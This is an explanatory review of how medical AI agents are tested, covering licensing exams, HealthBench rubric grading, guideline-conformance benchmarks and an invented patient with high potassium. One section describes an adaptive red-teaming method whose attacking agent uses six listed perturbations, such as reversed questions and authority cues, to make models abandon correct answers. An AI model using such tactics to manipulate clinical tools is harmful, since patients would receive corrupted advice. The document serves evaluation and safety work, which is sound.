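# Testing the clinical safety of medical AI agents against guidelines, for hallucination and in real care

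## What medical agents do and what makes a recommendation unsafe

A medical agent is a language model that works through a clinical task in several steps. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The agent reads a patient's records, calls tools such as a laboratory database or a drug-interaction checker, and then recommends or takes an action. When it gives advice about a particular patient that a clinician may accept or reject, it counts as clinical decision support, a category of software much older than language models.

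A chatbot answering one question has an easier job than an agent, because someone has already typed in the facts. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), named after a popular set of medical licensing questions, describes how a doctor at a first appointment may have neither the history nor the test results, and has to ask for them while avoiding pointless questions and tests. An agent does part of this gathering. It may have to detect that a result is missing and look for it in a second system before advising. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a misread date near the start can lead to a wrong dose.

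### Levels of autonomy

How much harm a mistake can do depends on what the software is allowed to do with its conclusion. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models into four levels on that basis. An L0 system gives general information, such as what an MRI scan is, but no advice about a particular person. An L1 system extracts and combines information, for instance by pulling the list of drugs out of a discharge note. An L2 system supports decisions. Given a case summary, it answers whether an MRI is appropriate for this patient, but a clinician has to turn the answer into an order by hand, which adds work and allows copying errors. An L3 system plans and uses tools under supervision. In the MRI case, it gathers the earlier results, drafts the order and queues it for a clinician to sign.

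Each level keeps the risks of the levels below it and adds new ones. An L3 system can get a fact wrong, as at L0, or drop a drug from the list, as at L1, and it can also reach the right conclusion but send the hospital's software a faulty order. Ye and colleagues therefore ask for different evidence at each level. At the lowest level, they want faithfulness to sources. At L2, they want consistent reasoning and calibration, meaning that the system's confidence matches how often it is right. At L3, they want proof that every order matches the clinical intent, and a log from which someone can reconstruct what happened. They reserve the word "agent" for L3, but common usage also includes systems that search a record in several steps and end with a recommendation.

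Doctors' use so far leans towards the lower levels. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed US doctors in January and February 2026, and 72% of those who answered the question on use had at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports a newer survey in which use had risen sharply over the year and many doctors used AI to make clinical decisions.

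Patients also use chatbots without a clinician involved. In June 2026, 34% of US adults said they use one for health reasons, even if rarely, and 20% said they use one to understand lab results, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*.

### An invented patient

A made-up case shows what can go wrong. A 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin, which lowers blood sugar, and ramipril, which lowers blood pressure but tends to raise potassium. A blood test shows that her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) has fallen from 52 to 28. This is an estimate of how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size, and it is around 90 or more in a healthy young adult. Her potassium is high, at 6.1 mmol/L (millimoles per litre). Too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and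 an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, can reveal this. Her record contains no ECG. Her general practitioner asks an agent what to do next.

Most of the answer comes from two pieces of British guidance. *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) gives the UK Kidney Association's recommendations on high potassium (hyperkalaemia) and puts the threshold at 5.5. Those recommendations were due for review in October 2026. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, updated its advice on diabetes drugs in February 2026. The metformin threshold below comes from NICE's *Type 2 diabetes in adults*, and the others come from Alfonzo and colleagues.

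| What is at issue | Threshold | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| High potassium found outside hospital | 6.0 to 6.4 ("moderate") | Repeat the test within a day; hospital assessment if she is acutely unwell, particularly with acute kidney injury |
| High potassium in a hospital patient | 6.0 or above | Urgent ECG |
| Ramipril | Potassium 6.0 or above | Stop, unless she qualifies for a potassium binder |
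| Metformin | eGFR below 30 in chronic kidney disease | Do not use |
| Starting spironolactone or a similar drug | Potassium above 5.0, or eGFR below 30 | Avoid |

The case requires more judgment than the table suggests, because the right response depends on how quickly her eGFR fell, which her record does not show. A drop of this size within a week or so would point to acute kidney injury, and Alfonzo and colleagues would then refer her to hospital. If the drop took two years and she feels well, a repeat test by the next working day is enough.

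The exception for ramipril has also changed since 2023. A patient who qualifies for a potassium binder, a drug that traps potassium in the gut, may be able to stay on ramipril. NICE has lowered the qualifying potassium level for one binder from 6.0 to 5.5, according to the charity Kidney Care UK. But the rule still requires persistently high potassium and she has had only one reading, so the ramipril should stop for now.

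Her metformin prescription should have changed earlier if her eGFR fell gradually. The rule on Diabetes on the Net, a site for diabetes professionals, is to cut the dose to 1 g a day below an eGFR of 45 and write no new prescriptions below 30. Her eGFR fell below both thresholds between two consecutive recorded values.

### Five ways the advice can fail

Suppose the agent writes a sensible note about diet and blood sugar and recommends a review in three months. Every sentence in it may be true, and she could still have a cardiac arrest before the review. Failing to recommend something the patient needs is an error of omission. Here the agent left out an urgent repeat potassium test and an ECG. She needs the repeat test wherever she is, but Alfonzo and colleagues wrote the ECG rule for people in hospital. An agent advising a general practitioner could leave out the ECG without breaking a written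 rule, though a careful doctor might well want one at a potassium of 6.1. Omissions are hard to spot in testing because whoever marks the answer has to know what it should contain.

An error of commission is a recommendation that does the patient more harm than good. If asked to replace the ramipril, the agent might suggest spironolactone, which also lowers blood pressure and raises potassium. Her potassium and her eGFR each rule it out. A less obvious error would be choosing trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection. Alfonzo and colleagues advise caution with trimethoprim in people who have poor kidney function or take drugs such as ramipril. It would be an ordinary choice for many patients with the same infection, so the error is in choosing it for this particular patient, and a test of general drug knowledge could easily miss it.

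The note could also contain the words "the ECG is normal" when she has had no ECG. A hallucination is content that a model states as fact although it is false or has no support in its sources. An invented finding, such as a test result or symptom that the record does not contain, is a hallucination about the patient. This one is dangerous because Alfonzo and colleagues make intravenous calcium, which protects the heart, depend on ECG changes, and a doctor who believes that a normal tracing exists has little reason to order another. It also hides the omission, since a colleague who checks the note for an ECG will find one recorded.

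The agent might also advise her to continue metformin, which is a plain breach of a guideline. Failing kidneys clear the drug slowly, and a build-up can make the blood dangerously acidic. Guideline conformance, the share of applicable recommendations that a system's advice follows, is the natural measure of this kind of failure, although someone must first decide which recommendations apply. The same advice would have been correct at her earlier eGFR of 52, so the agent could be using an outdated value or could be unaware of the rule, and a conformance score alone does not distinguish the two.

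Stopping metformin leaves her diabetes undertreated, and an agent can follow the guidance on what to prescribe instead and still go wrong. For an eGFR between 20 and 30, NICE's *Initial medicines* (2026) recommends dapagliflozin or empagliflozin together with a DPP-4 inhibitor, another type of glucose-lowering drug. The first two are SGLT-2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass sugar, and water with it, into the urine. Suppose a nurse's note elsewhere in the record describes her as frail and dizzy on standing. NICE restricts SGLT-2 inhibitors in frail people to those who would not be at risk of problems such as low blood pressure or fluid loss from the drug. For frail people who would be at risk and cannot take metformin, it suggests considering a DPP-4 inhibitor alone.

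Both sets of recommendations apply to her, but they lead to different prescriptions. A test based only on the kidney recommendations would give the riskier prescription full marks. NICE's *Prescribing guide* (2026) states that treatment recommendations do not override the responsibility to make decisions that suit the individual, in consultation with them.

These failures overlap. The missing potassium test is both an omission and a guideline breach, and the spironolactone recommendation is both an error of commission and a breach. Researchers must choose whether to count such errors once or twice, so two teams could report different totals for the same advice.

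### Measuring the failures

Simply counting errors gives a forgotten diet leaflet the same weight as a forgotten potassium test. Severity tiers correct for this by grading the harm an error could cause as mild, moderate or severe, using World Health Organization definitions. Roughly, mild harm is short-lived and needs little or no treatment, moderate harm needs extra treatment or a longer hospital stay, and severe harm threatens life or does major lasting damage. The forgotten potassium test belongs in the severe tier. Raters could disagree about the metformin, because the acid build-up is rare but can kill.

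Some of an agent's work is sorting patients into those who need action and those who do not, and two figures measure how well it does this. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a problem whom the agent flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom it does not flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need an urgent potassium test. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the agent flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5, and it also flags 95 of the other 950. Only about a third of its 140 warnings are correct. Clinic staff who get about two false alarms for every true one may start to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

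Free-text advice needs a different scoring method. Testers often start with a vignette, a short written patient case made or edited for testing. Experts then write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answer, such as "recommends a repeat potassium test within a day" or "reports no ECG result". Because doctors' time is expensive, testers often use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers against the rubric. Ye and colleagues warn that such graders can favour longer answers and their own output, and they advise regular spot checks by people.

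Developers often try to prevent factual errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model searches medical sources and bases its answer on what it finds. This can help with rules that change, such as those on metformin and potassium binders, as long as the search returns the current version.

The risk to the patient depends on both how often the agent errs and how many of its errors the clinician catches. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It matters a great deal at L3, where the order is already drafted and needs only a signature. Ye and colleagues point to busy workflows and long sessions as reasons why critical review is hard to sustain at this level.

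The evidence comes in several kinds, which run roughly from the cheapest and most artificial to the most expensive and closest to patients. Examination questions and graded conversations come first, followed by tests against clinical guidelines, specialists' ratings of the harm in each recommended action, and tests for invented findings and false medical facts. In simulated cases, the agent has to order and interpret medical tests itself. Tests on stored records use real patients' untidy files instead of written cases. Randomised experiments include doctors and lay users, and audits and trials in working clinics include patients under treatment. A hospital that wants to deploy an agent then needs a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

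## Examination questions and graded conversations

### Licensing questions

The easiest way to test a medical model is with exam questions that already have an answer key. MedQA, the best-known set, draws on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the US. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and lists four or five possible diagnoses or next steps. The model picks one, software compares the choice with the key, and the score is the share of correct answers. Random guessing among four options averages 25%, and the usual pass mark is about 60%.

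Software can mark correct exam answers wrong because of their format. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed this in early trials for *Medmarks*, which ran 30 medical tests on 61 models. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph where the software expected a letter. The score also ignores severity, since an answer that would kill the patient loses one mark, the same as any other wrong answer.

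Scores on medical licensing questions rose quickly. In 2023, ChatGPT got 38% of 281 questions from Japan's licensing exam right and Microsoft's Bing chatbot got 78%, according to *Beyond the Pass Mark*. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the 2019 and 2025 editions of the same exam, with no significant difference between any two. On US licensing questions, Google's Gemini reached 97.4% in a 2026 study reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), MedQA is now saturated, meaning that the best models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

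### HealthBench

People who consult a chatbot do not give it four answers to choose from. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released HealthBench, which tests free-text replies in 5,000 health conversations. For scoring the replies, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a newer Chinese test, notes that models generated most of the conversations.

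Scoring starts with the model under test, which reads a conversation and answers the last message. An automated grader, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version, then takes the criteria one at a time and decides whether the reply meets each. A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, set out, and the negative points are for things a reply should not contain. The score for one conversation is

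score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

and the model's overall score is the average over conversations.

For example, a physician might write four criteria for the 71-year-old woman with a potassium of 6.1. Recommending a repeat potassium test within a day earns 10 points, stopping metformin earns 6, and explaining the results in plain language earns 4. Reporting an ECG that she never had loses 8. A reply that only orders the potassium test scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. A reply that stops the metformin and explains the results in plain language, but never mentions potassium, also scores 50%. Adding the invented ECG to that second reply lowers its score to 10%.

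So points for courtesy and completeness can offset a dangerous omission. *ClinConsensus* calls such scoring compensatory and uses a threshold instead, counting a reply only if it meets enough of a case's 30 criteria.

HealthBench scores vary widely between parts of the test. In OpenAI's own 2025 chart, its o3 model scored 59.8% on the full set, 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations, and 92.8% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. The study that EMARKETER reported gives newer figures for open-ended health conversations, with GPT-5.2 at 88.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 77.0%. The increase from o3's 59.8% to GPT-5.2's 88.0% may not reflect progress alone, since o3's own score varies by 61 points depending on the subset.

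OpenAI followed up in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians wrote the conversations, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Scores are much lower on this test. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists 59 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for plain GPT-5.4, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are from spring 2026, and newer models have come out since. OpenAI created the test and also sells the product with the best score in its own comparison.

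OpenAI reports that its models' answers met more of the criteria than physicians' written answers on both tests. Some of that lead may come from length, because more complete answers score higher on a rubric and doctors tend to write short replies.

### How far to trust the grader

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians' grades about as often as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's comparison used 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 replies, but it covered only 34 consensus criteria, which many conversations share. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, and the comparison does not cover those. They made up 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the same grader on Google's AI search summaries.

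A smaller experiment gives some reason for worry. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A careful reply would admit that something was missing or ask about it. Four models answered and then graded all the replies. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model wrote each one.

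The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the replies and the other accepted 70%. The four automated graders accepted between 66% and 84%. All four were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four graders accepted. GPT-5.5 also graded its own replies more leniently than the other three graders did, rating 14% of them overconfident compared with their average of 30%.

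I would not rely on the exact numbers. Afrasyab works for a company, wrote the paper alone and judged that 14 of the 33 shortened prompts behind the sample were still answerable. The two clinicians also disagreed on a quarter of the replies. Still, most of the errors make a model look safer than it is.

Research teams also use different graders. Warner and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, and Shi and colleagues used GPT-4. HealthBench scores from different papers may therefore differ because of the grader used.

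### Changing the question but not the medicine

If a model reasons from medical knowledge, rewording the answer options should make little difference. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models then answered both versions of those 68.

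*Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) proposed the same test for GPT-5 as future work. In July 2026, Afrasyab ran nearly the same test with four newer models and 100 MedQA questions.

| Model | Year of test | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 2025 | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 88% | 62% |
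| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2025 | 81% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2026 | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 96% | 94% |

The newer models lose 2 to 10 points, while most of the older ones lost more than 25. The two older models that lost the least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only two of the six trained to reason at length before answering. The 2026 figures may overstate the drop, because Afrasyab removed the right option automatically, with no clinician to throw out questions where another option was defensible. Bedi and colleagues had to drop about a third of theirs. On the other hand, the 2026 prompt warned the models that the answer might not be listed, which makes the task easier.

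The problem persists on harder material. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made the same change to difficult cases published in the medical journal *JAMA*, and GPT-5.2 picked a wrong option about half the time. When "I don't know" replaced "None of the above" as an option, the model chose it in only about 25% of cases. Guo and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, without the long reasoning that Afrasyab allowed. Their cases also ended with "What would you do next?", a question that can have more than one reasonable answer. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

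Shuffling the answer options also affected an older model more than newer ones. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reordered the options in MedQA questions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 76.5% to 32.0%. Shuffling did not significantly change the scores of Afrasyab's four newer models.

#### An attacker that adapts

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, went further with a method called DAS (dynamic, automatic and systematic red-teaming). Red-teaming means trying on purpose to make a system fail. The 15 models in the main study included o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and their median MedQA score was 86%. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and set an attacking agent on them. The agent had six tools:

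- replacing the right option with "None of the options are correct"
- turning the question round, so that it asks which treatment is *not* the best
- doubling the number of options to eight
- adding irrelevant but realistic detail
- adding a cue that invites a known reasoning error, such as an appeal to authority
- changing a vital sign or lab value to something physically impossible

The attacker read each reply, picked or combined tools, and had up to five rounds. In the median model, 94% of previously correct answers became wrong, as did 69% in o4-mini, the most robust model.

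The 94% is the chance that at least one of several chosen attacks works, so I think it is a mistake to quote it as an error rate, as people sometimes do. If a single change flipped an answer 40% of the time, five independent tries would flip it at least once 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time. The most effective single attack was the reversed question, which worked 60% of the time on average, but Pan and colleagues class it as implausible in a clinic. The result shows that an attacker can nearly always find a weak spot, but it doesn't measure how often a busy doctor would hit one by accident.

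The same paper also tested attacks on HealthBench replies. On 192 conversations, the best model, o3, scored only 42% before any attack. In about 76% of cases, the attacker then made the six best models break a criterion they had met. MedGemma, Google's medical model, ranked higher on HealthBench than on the paper's other test, and GPT-4o ranked lower.

For bias, Pan and colleagues used 415 clinical scenarios and changed only things that should not affect care. Adding one sentence that invited a reasoning error, such as a senior colleague's opinion or a memorable recent case, changed the recommendation in 81% of tests. Changing the patient's ethnicity, housing, gender or income did so in 24%, and changes of language or emotional tone had about the same effect. (The paper also measured hallucination, which needs different tests.)

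Newer work also suggests that models are biased. Researchers put MedGuard, a set of 1,000 safety questions, to 16 models, and the average score for treating patients of different races alike was 0.11 out of 1, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026). The test counts any change in a prediction as a failure. That is fair for most uses of race but less so for sex, which does affect the risk of dying.

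All the DAS models date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 retests by Afrasyab and by Guo and colleagues use fixed changes, so they don't show how newer models would perform against an attacker that adapts.

### Differential and final diagnosis

Before settling on a diagnosis, a doctor draws up a differential, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and orders tests to narrow it down. MedQA mostly doesn't test this step, but Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) scored it separately in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. Their team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case came in stages, with questions on the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

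Mass General Brigham announced that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but that failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

The second number comes from "select all that apply" questions about the differential, where an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct condition and left out every incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently. It gets the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%. Overall accuracy in the study was between 81% and 90%. A regression in the same paper estimated that models scored about 21 percentage points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but much smaller than an 80% failure rate suggests.

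All-or-nothing marking also doesn't show what kind of mistake a model made. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. A model that listed two conditions too many would get the same failing mark, though that error is usually safer.

For their summary score, they plot a model's accuracy in five domains on a five-pointed chart and report the area of the shape as a share of the maximum. If accuracy is *a* in every domain, the score is *a*². Grok 4's top score of 0.78 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%, and the 0.64 of the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to about 80%. Squaring widens the gaps between models but barely changes their order, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by plain accuracy.

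The researchers also left optional reasoning settings and web search off. The scores could be higher with both on, as many users would have them. However, the cases are public, so some models may have been trained on them, which would raise their scores.

In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the senior author, Marc Succi, compared the models' strong final diagnoses, made after somebody had already gathered the facts, to "an open book test".

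### What a tidy case leaves out

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, build on this point with a broader argument about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) when no clinician is involved. They describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. The chatbot does not ask and assigns her to routine follow-up.

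A written exam case would have included the sudden onset, because whoever wrote it knew that it mattered. The model would probably have got that case right. So a complete case cannot test whether the model asks for what is missing, and this is where the danger lies. Sivanathan and colleagues add that errors in triage have very unequal costs, since one missed bleed outweighs many unnecessary scans, while an exam counts them equally. They cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with a full history. With only a fifth of the information left, this rose to just 13.8%. (The lead authors work at a company, Atman Labs.)

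I find the argument convincing for cases that a model passes, but written cases can still reveal unsafe triage. A model that underestimates the urgency of a fully described emergency is unlikely to do better when the description is vague. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The tool recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

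A low exam score is also a good reason to reject a model, though a high score is a poor reason to approve one. Saturation affects only the strongest models. The mean MedQA score across the models that Warner and colleagues tested was 78.4%, which leaves plenty of room to tell good models from bad ones. When given two options, the smallest models in Guo and colleagues' study did little better than chance, while GPT-5.2 scored over 90%. A hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers can therefore use exam scores to rule out quite a few candidates very cheaply. Specialists would have to judge separately how closely the scores track harm to patients.

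### Three explanations for the gap

There are at least three reasons why a model could do well on exams and badly elsewhere, and they call for different remedies.

**Contamination** means that the questions and their answers were in the model's training text, so the model reproduces answers it appears to work out. This can happen with public questions. Bing could search the web during the Japanese exam test, and the researchers had to exclude 14 questions because it had found a site with the answers. GPT-4o-mini's sharp drop in score after shuffling is also consistent with contamination, since a model that had memorised "question 212, answer C" would fail in this way. If contamination fully explained the high scores, they should fall sharply on new questions, but *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-maximum scores on both published questions and ones newly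 written by experts.

**Shortcuts** are clues in the wording or the options that lead a model to the right answer without medical knowledge. They can work on questions the model has never seen, so new questions alone do not expose them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Readiness* that leading models often answered correctly even without the image the question was about. The options can also be clues. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 97.1% on multiple-choice questions about MRI physics and scanners, but only 60.3% in a version meant to separate knowledge from recognising the right option. The remedy is to alter or remove the clues, as Bedi and colleagues did.

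An exam can **test the wrong skill** even when the model hasn't cheated. A model may know the medicine well and still not notice that a fact is missing, ask for it, or lower its confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 94% of Afrasyab's MedQA questions correctly, but it gave an overconfident reply to 14% to 36% of the shortened conversations, depending on the grader.

I think this third explanation now matters most for the strongest current models. Contamination and shortcuts still inflate some scores, but shuffling the options barely changes these models' scores, and replacing answers lowers them much less than it did for models from 2024. If a hospital wrote a new exam, kept it secret and shuffled every option, it still would not learn whether an agent would notice that the woman with high potassium has had no ECG.

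## Tests against clinical guidelines

Exam questions are written to have one right answer, but for a real treatment decision, the closest thing to an answer key is a clinical guideline. This is a set of recommendations that an expert panel writes after reviewing the research. Guidelines take some work to turn into tests, but they list the care a patient should receive, so graders can use them to check for omissions as well as wrong answers.

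### From a sentence to a test

One example is the rule that people with an eGFR below 30 should not use metformin. The FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, published a fuller version when it replaced blood creatinine alone with eGFR as the measure for this decision. A tester needs six things from such a rule.

| What the tester needs | Metformin and kidney function, US rule |
|---|---|
| Who it applies to | Anyone taking metformin or about to start it |
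| Action | Below 30: stop, or do not start. From 30 to 45: do not start; for those already taking it, weigh benefits and risks |
| Exceptions | Stop for a scan with iodine-based dye if eGFR is 30 to 60, or if the patient has a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure |
| Time limits | Measure eGFR before starting and at least once a year; after such a scan, measure it again at 48 hours before restarting |
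| Strength of evidence | Weak, and the question is still open below 30 |
| Version | April 2016 |

The entry on evidence comes from *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, a page by NIDDK, the US institute for diabetes and kidney research, in which a researcher calls the available studies "fairly poor". The rule is still strict because of the risk of acid build-up.

A test that leaves out one of these entries can mark bad advice as correct. Suppose a man with an eGFR of 55 takes metformin and is about to have a scan with iodine-based dye. A test that contains only the threshold of 30 would mark an agent correct for telling him to keep taking metformin, when he should stop it and have his kidneys checked two days later. The EU's regulator, the EMA, adds another exception in *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded*, which tells patients who become dehydrated to stop metformin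 for a short time and speak to their doctor.

Values close to the threshold make good test cases, because an agent that has learned the rule only roughly will often get them wrong. They also reveal differences between official sources. The next table shows what three such sources recommend for an adult with chronic kidney disease and newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The UK product information comes from the website emc.

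| eGFR | FDA (US) | emc (UK product information) | NICE (England, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Starting metformin not recommended | Metformin, up to 1,000 mg a day | Metformin with an SGLT-2 inhibitor |
| 30 | Starting metformin not recommended | Metformin, up to 1,000 mg a day | Dapagliflozin or empagliflozin, with a DPP-4 inhibitor |
| 29 | No metformin | No metformin | Dapagliflozin or empagliflozin, with a DPP-4 inhibitor |

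At an eGFR of 31, the correct answer differs between England and the US, so the vignette has to state the country. At exactly 30, the NICE recommendation leaves out metformin, although the committee's explanation excludes only people below 30. A careful tester would accept either answer at 30 or drop the case.

Pairs of cases that differ in one value test an agent better than single cases. A tester could describe a man in England who already takes 2,000 mg of metformin a day and change only his eGFR. At 31 the agent should halve the dose, and at 29 it should stop the drug. An agent that always recommends stopping would fail the first case. The pair tests only whether the agent applies the rule, because the man's actual risk hardly differs between the two values, since eGFR is an estimate and varies from one blood test to the next.

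A model can misapply a rule even when the prompt contains it. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2026) tested models on three intensive-care scoring systems, which convert measurements such as blood pressure into points through steps that software can check. The prompts contained the full rules and a worked example, yet Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, assigned the right points for age only 17% of the time and for potassium 85%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on thousands of worked cases was nearly perfect. Some of the failures may be formatting errors, because software parsed the answers. Data-privacy terms also kept the researchers from testing the large commercial models. For purely numerical rules, a simpler remedy is to have the agent call an ordinary program, which will apply a fixed threshold correctly every time.

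### Calculating conformance

Once testers have a set of such rules, they can calculate guideline conformance:

conformance = recommendations followed / recommendations applicable

Suppose an agent follows 97 of the 100 recommendations that apply across a set of cases, so its conformance is 97%. Ten of the 100 are safety-critical, meaning a miss could do serious harm. One example is stopping metformin at an eGFR of 28. If all three misses are among those ten, the agent's conformance on safety-critical recommendations is only 70%.

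A developer could raise overall conformance further without changing the agent, by adding easy items to the test. With another 100 routine recommendations, all followed, overall conformance rises to 98.5% (197 of 200), while conformance on safety-critical recommendations stays at 70%.

An average across recommendations also doesn't show how many patients get fully correct care. If an agent follows each recommendation 97% of the time and its errors are independent, only 74% of patients with ten applicable recommendations will get care that follows all ten (0.97¹⁰).

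Ten safety-critical items are also too few to give a precise result. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 89%. Even after a score of 10 out of 10, the agent could plausibly miss a quarter of such recommendations. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 safety-critical cases with no misses.

### A benchmark of 32,155 recommendations

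Writing that many cases by hand is expensive, so Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Their benchmark, CPGBench, draws on 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 by bodies in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. A language model extracted 32,155 recommendations from them, each with its context, action, goal, strength and date. An automatic filter then marked 6,632 as safety-critical, meaning that omitting the action, delaying it or doing it incorrectly could cause death, permanent disability or severe harm within hours to days.

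For every recommendation, a model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it. CPGBench uses each conversation in two tests. In the detection test, the model under test reads the whole conversation and must identify the recommendation and name the guideline it comes from. In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model under test writes the next reply. An automated grader checks whether that reply is consistent with the recommendation.

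| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation | Followed it, safety-critical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% | 49% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 71% | 5% | 49% | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 8% | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72% | 4% | 37% | 33% |
| Huatuo-o1 7B | 77% | 4% | 30% | 25% |
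| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 5% | 22% | 17% |

All eight models recognised recommendations far more often than they followed them. GPT-5 followed more recommendations than DeepSeek-R1 but recognised fewer, so a test of guideline knowledge would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 lower. When recommendations were safety-critical, every model recognised a larger share (87% for GPT-5) but followed a slightly smaller one. GPT-5 failed to follow about 2,570 of the 6,632 safety-critical recommendations.

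This result does not mean that GPT-5 gives dangerous advice 39% of the time. The model gets only one reply, and asking another question first would probably count as a miss, though a doctor might reasonably do so at the same point. Each conversation also has only one target, so other sound advice gets no credit.

Other errors push the scores up. In one case the guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for an eye cancer. GPT-4o mentioned only that "newer therapies, like immunotherapy" might be an option, and the grader accepted this. In the detection test, the grader usually gave full marks to answers that human annotators judged partly right.

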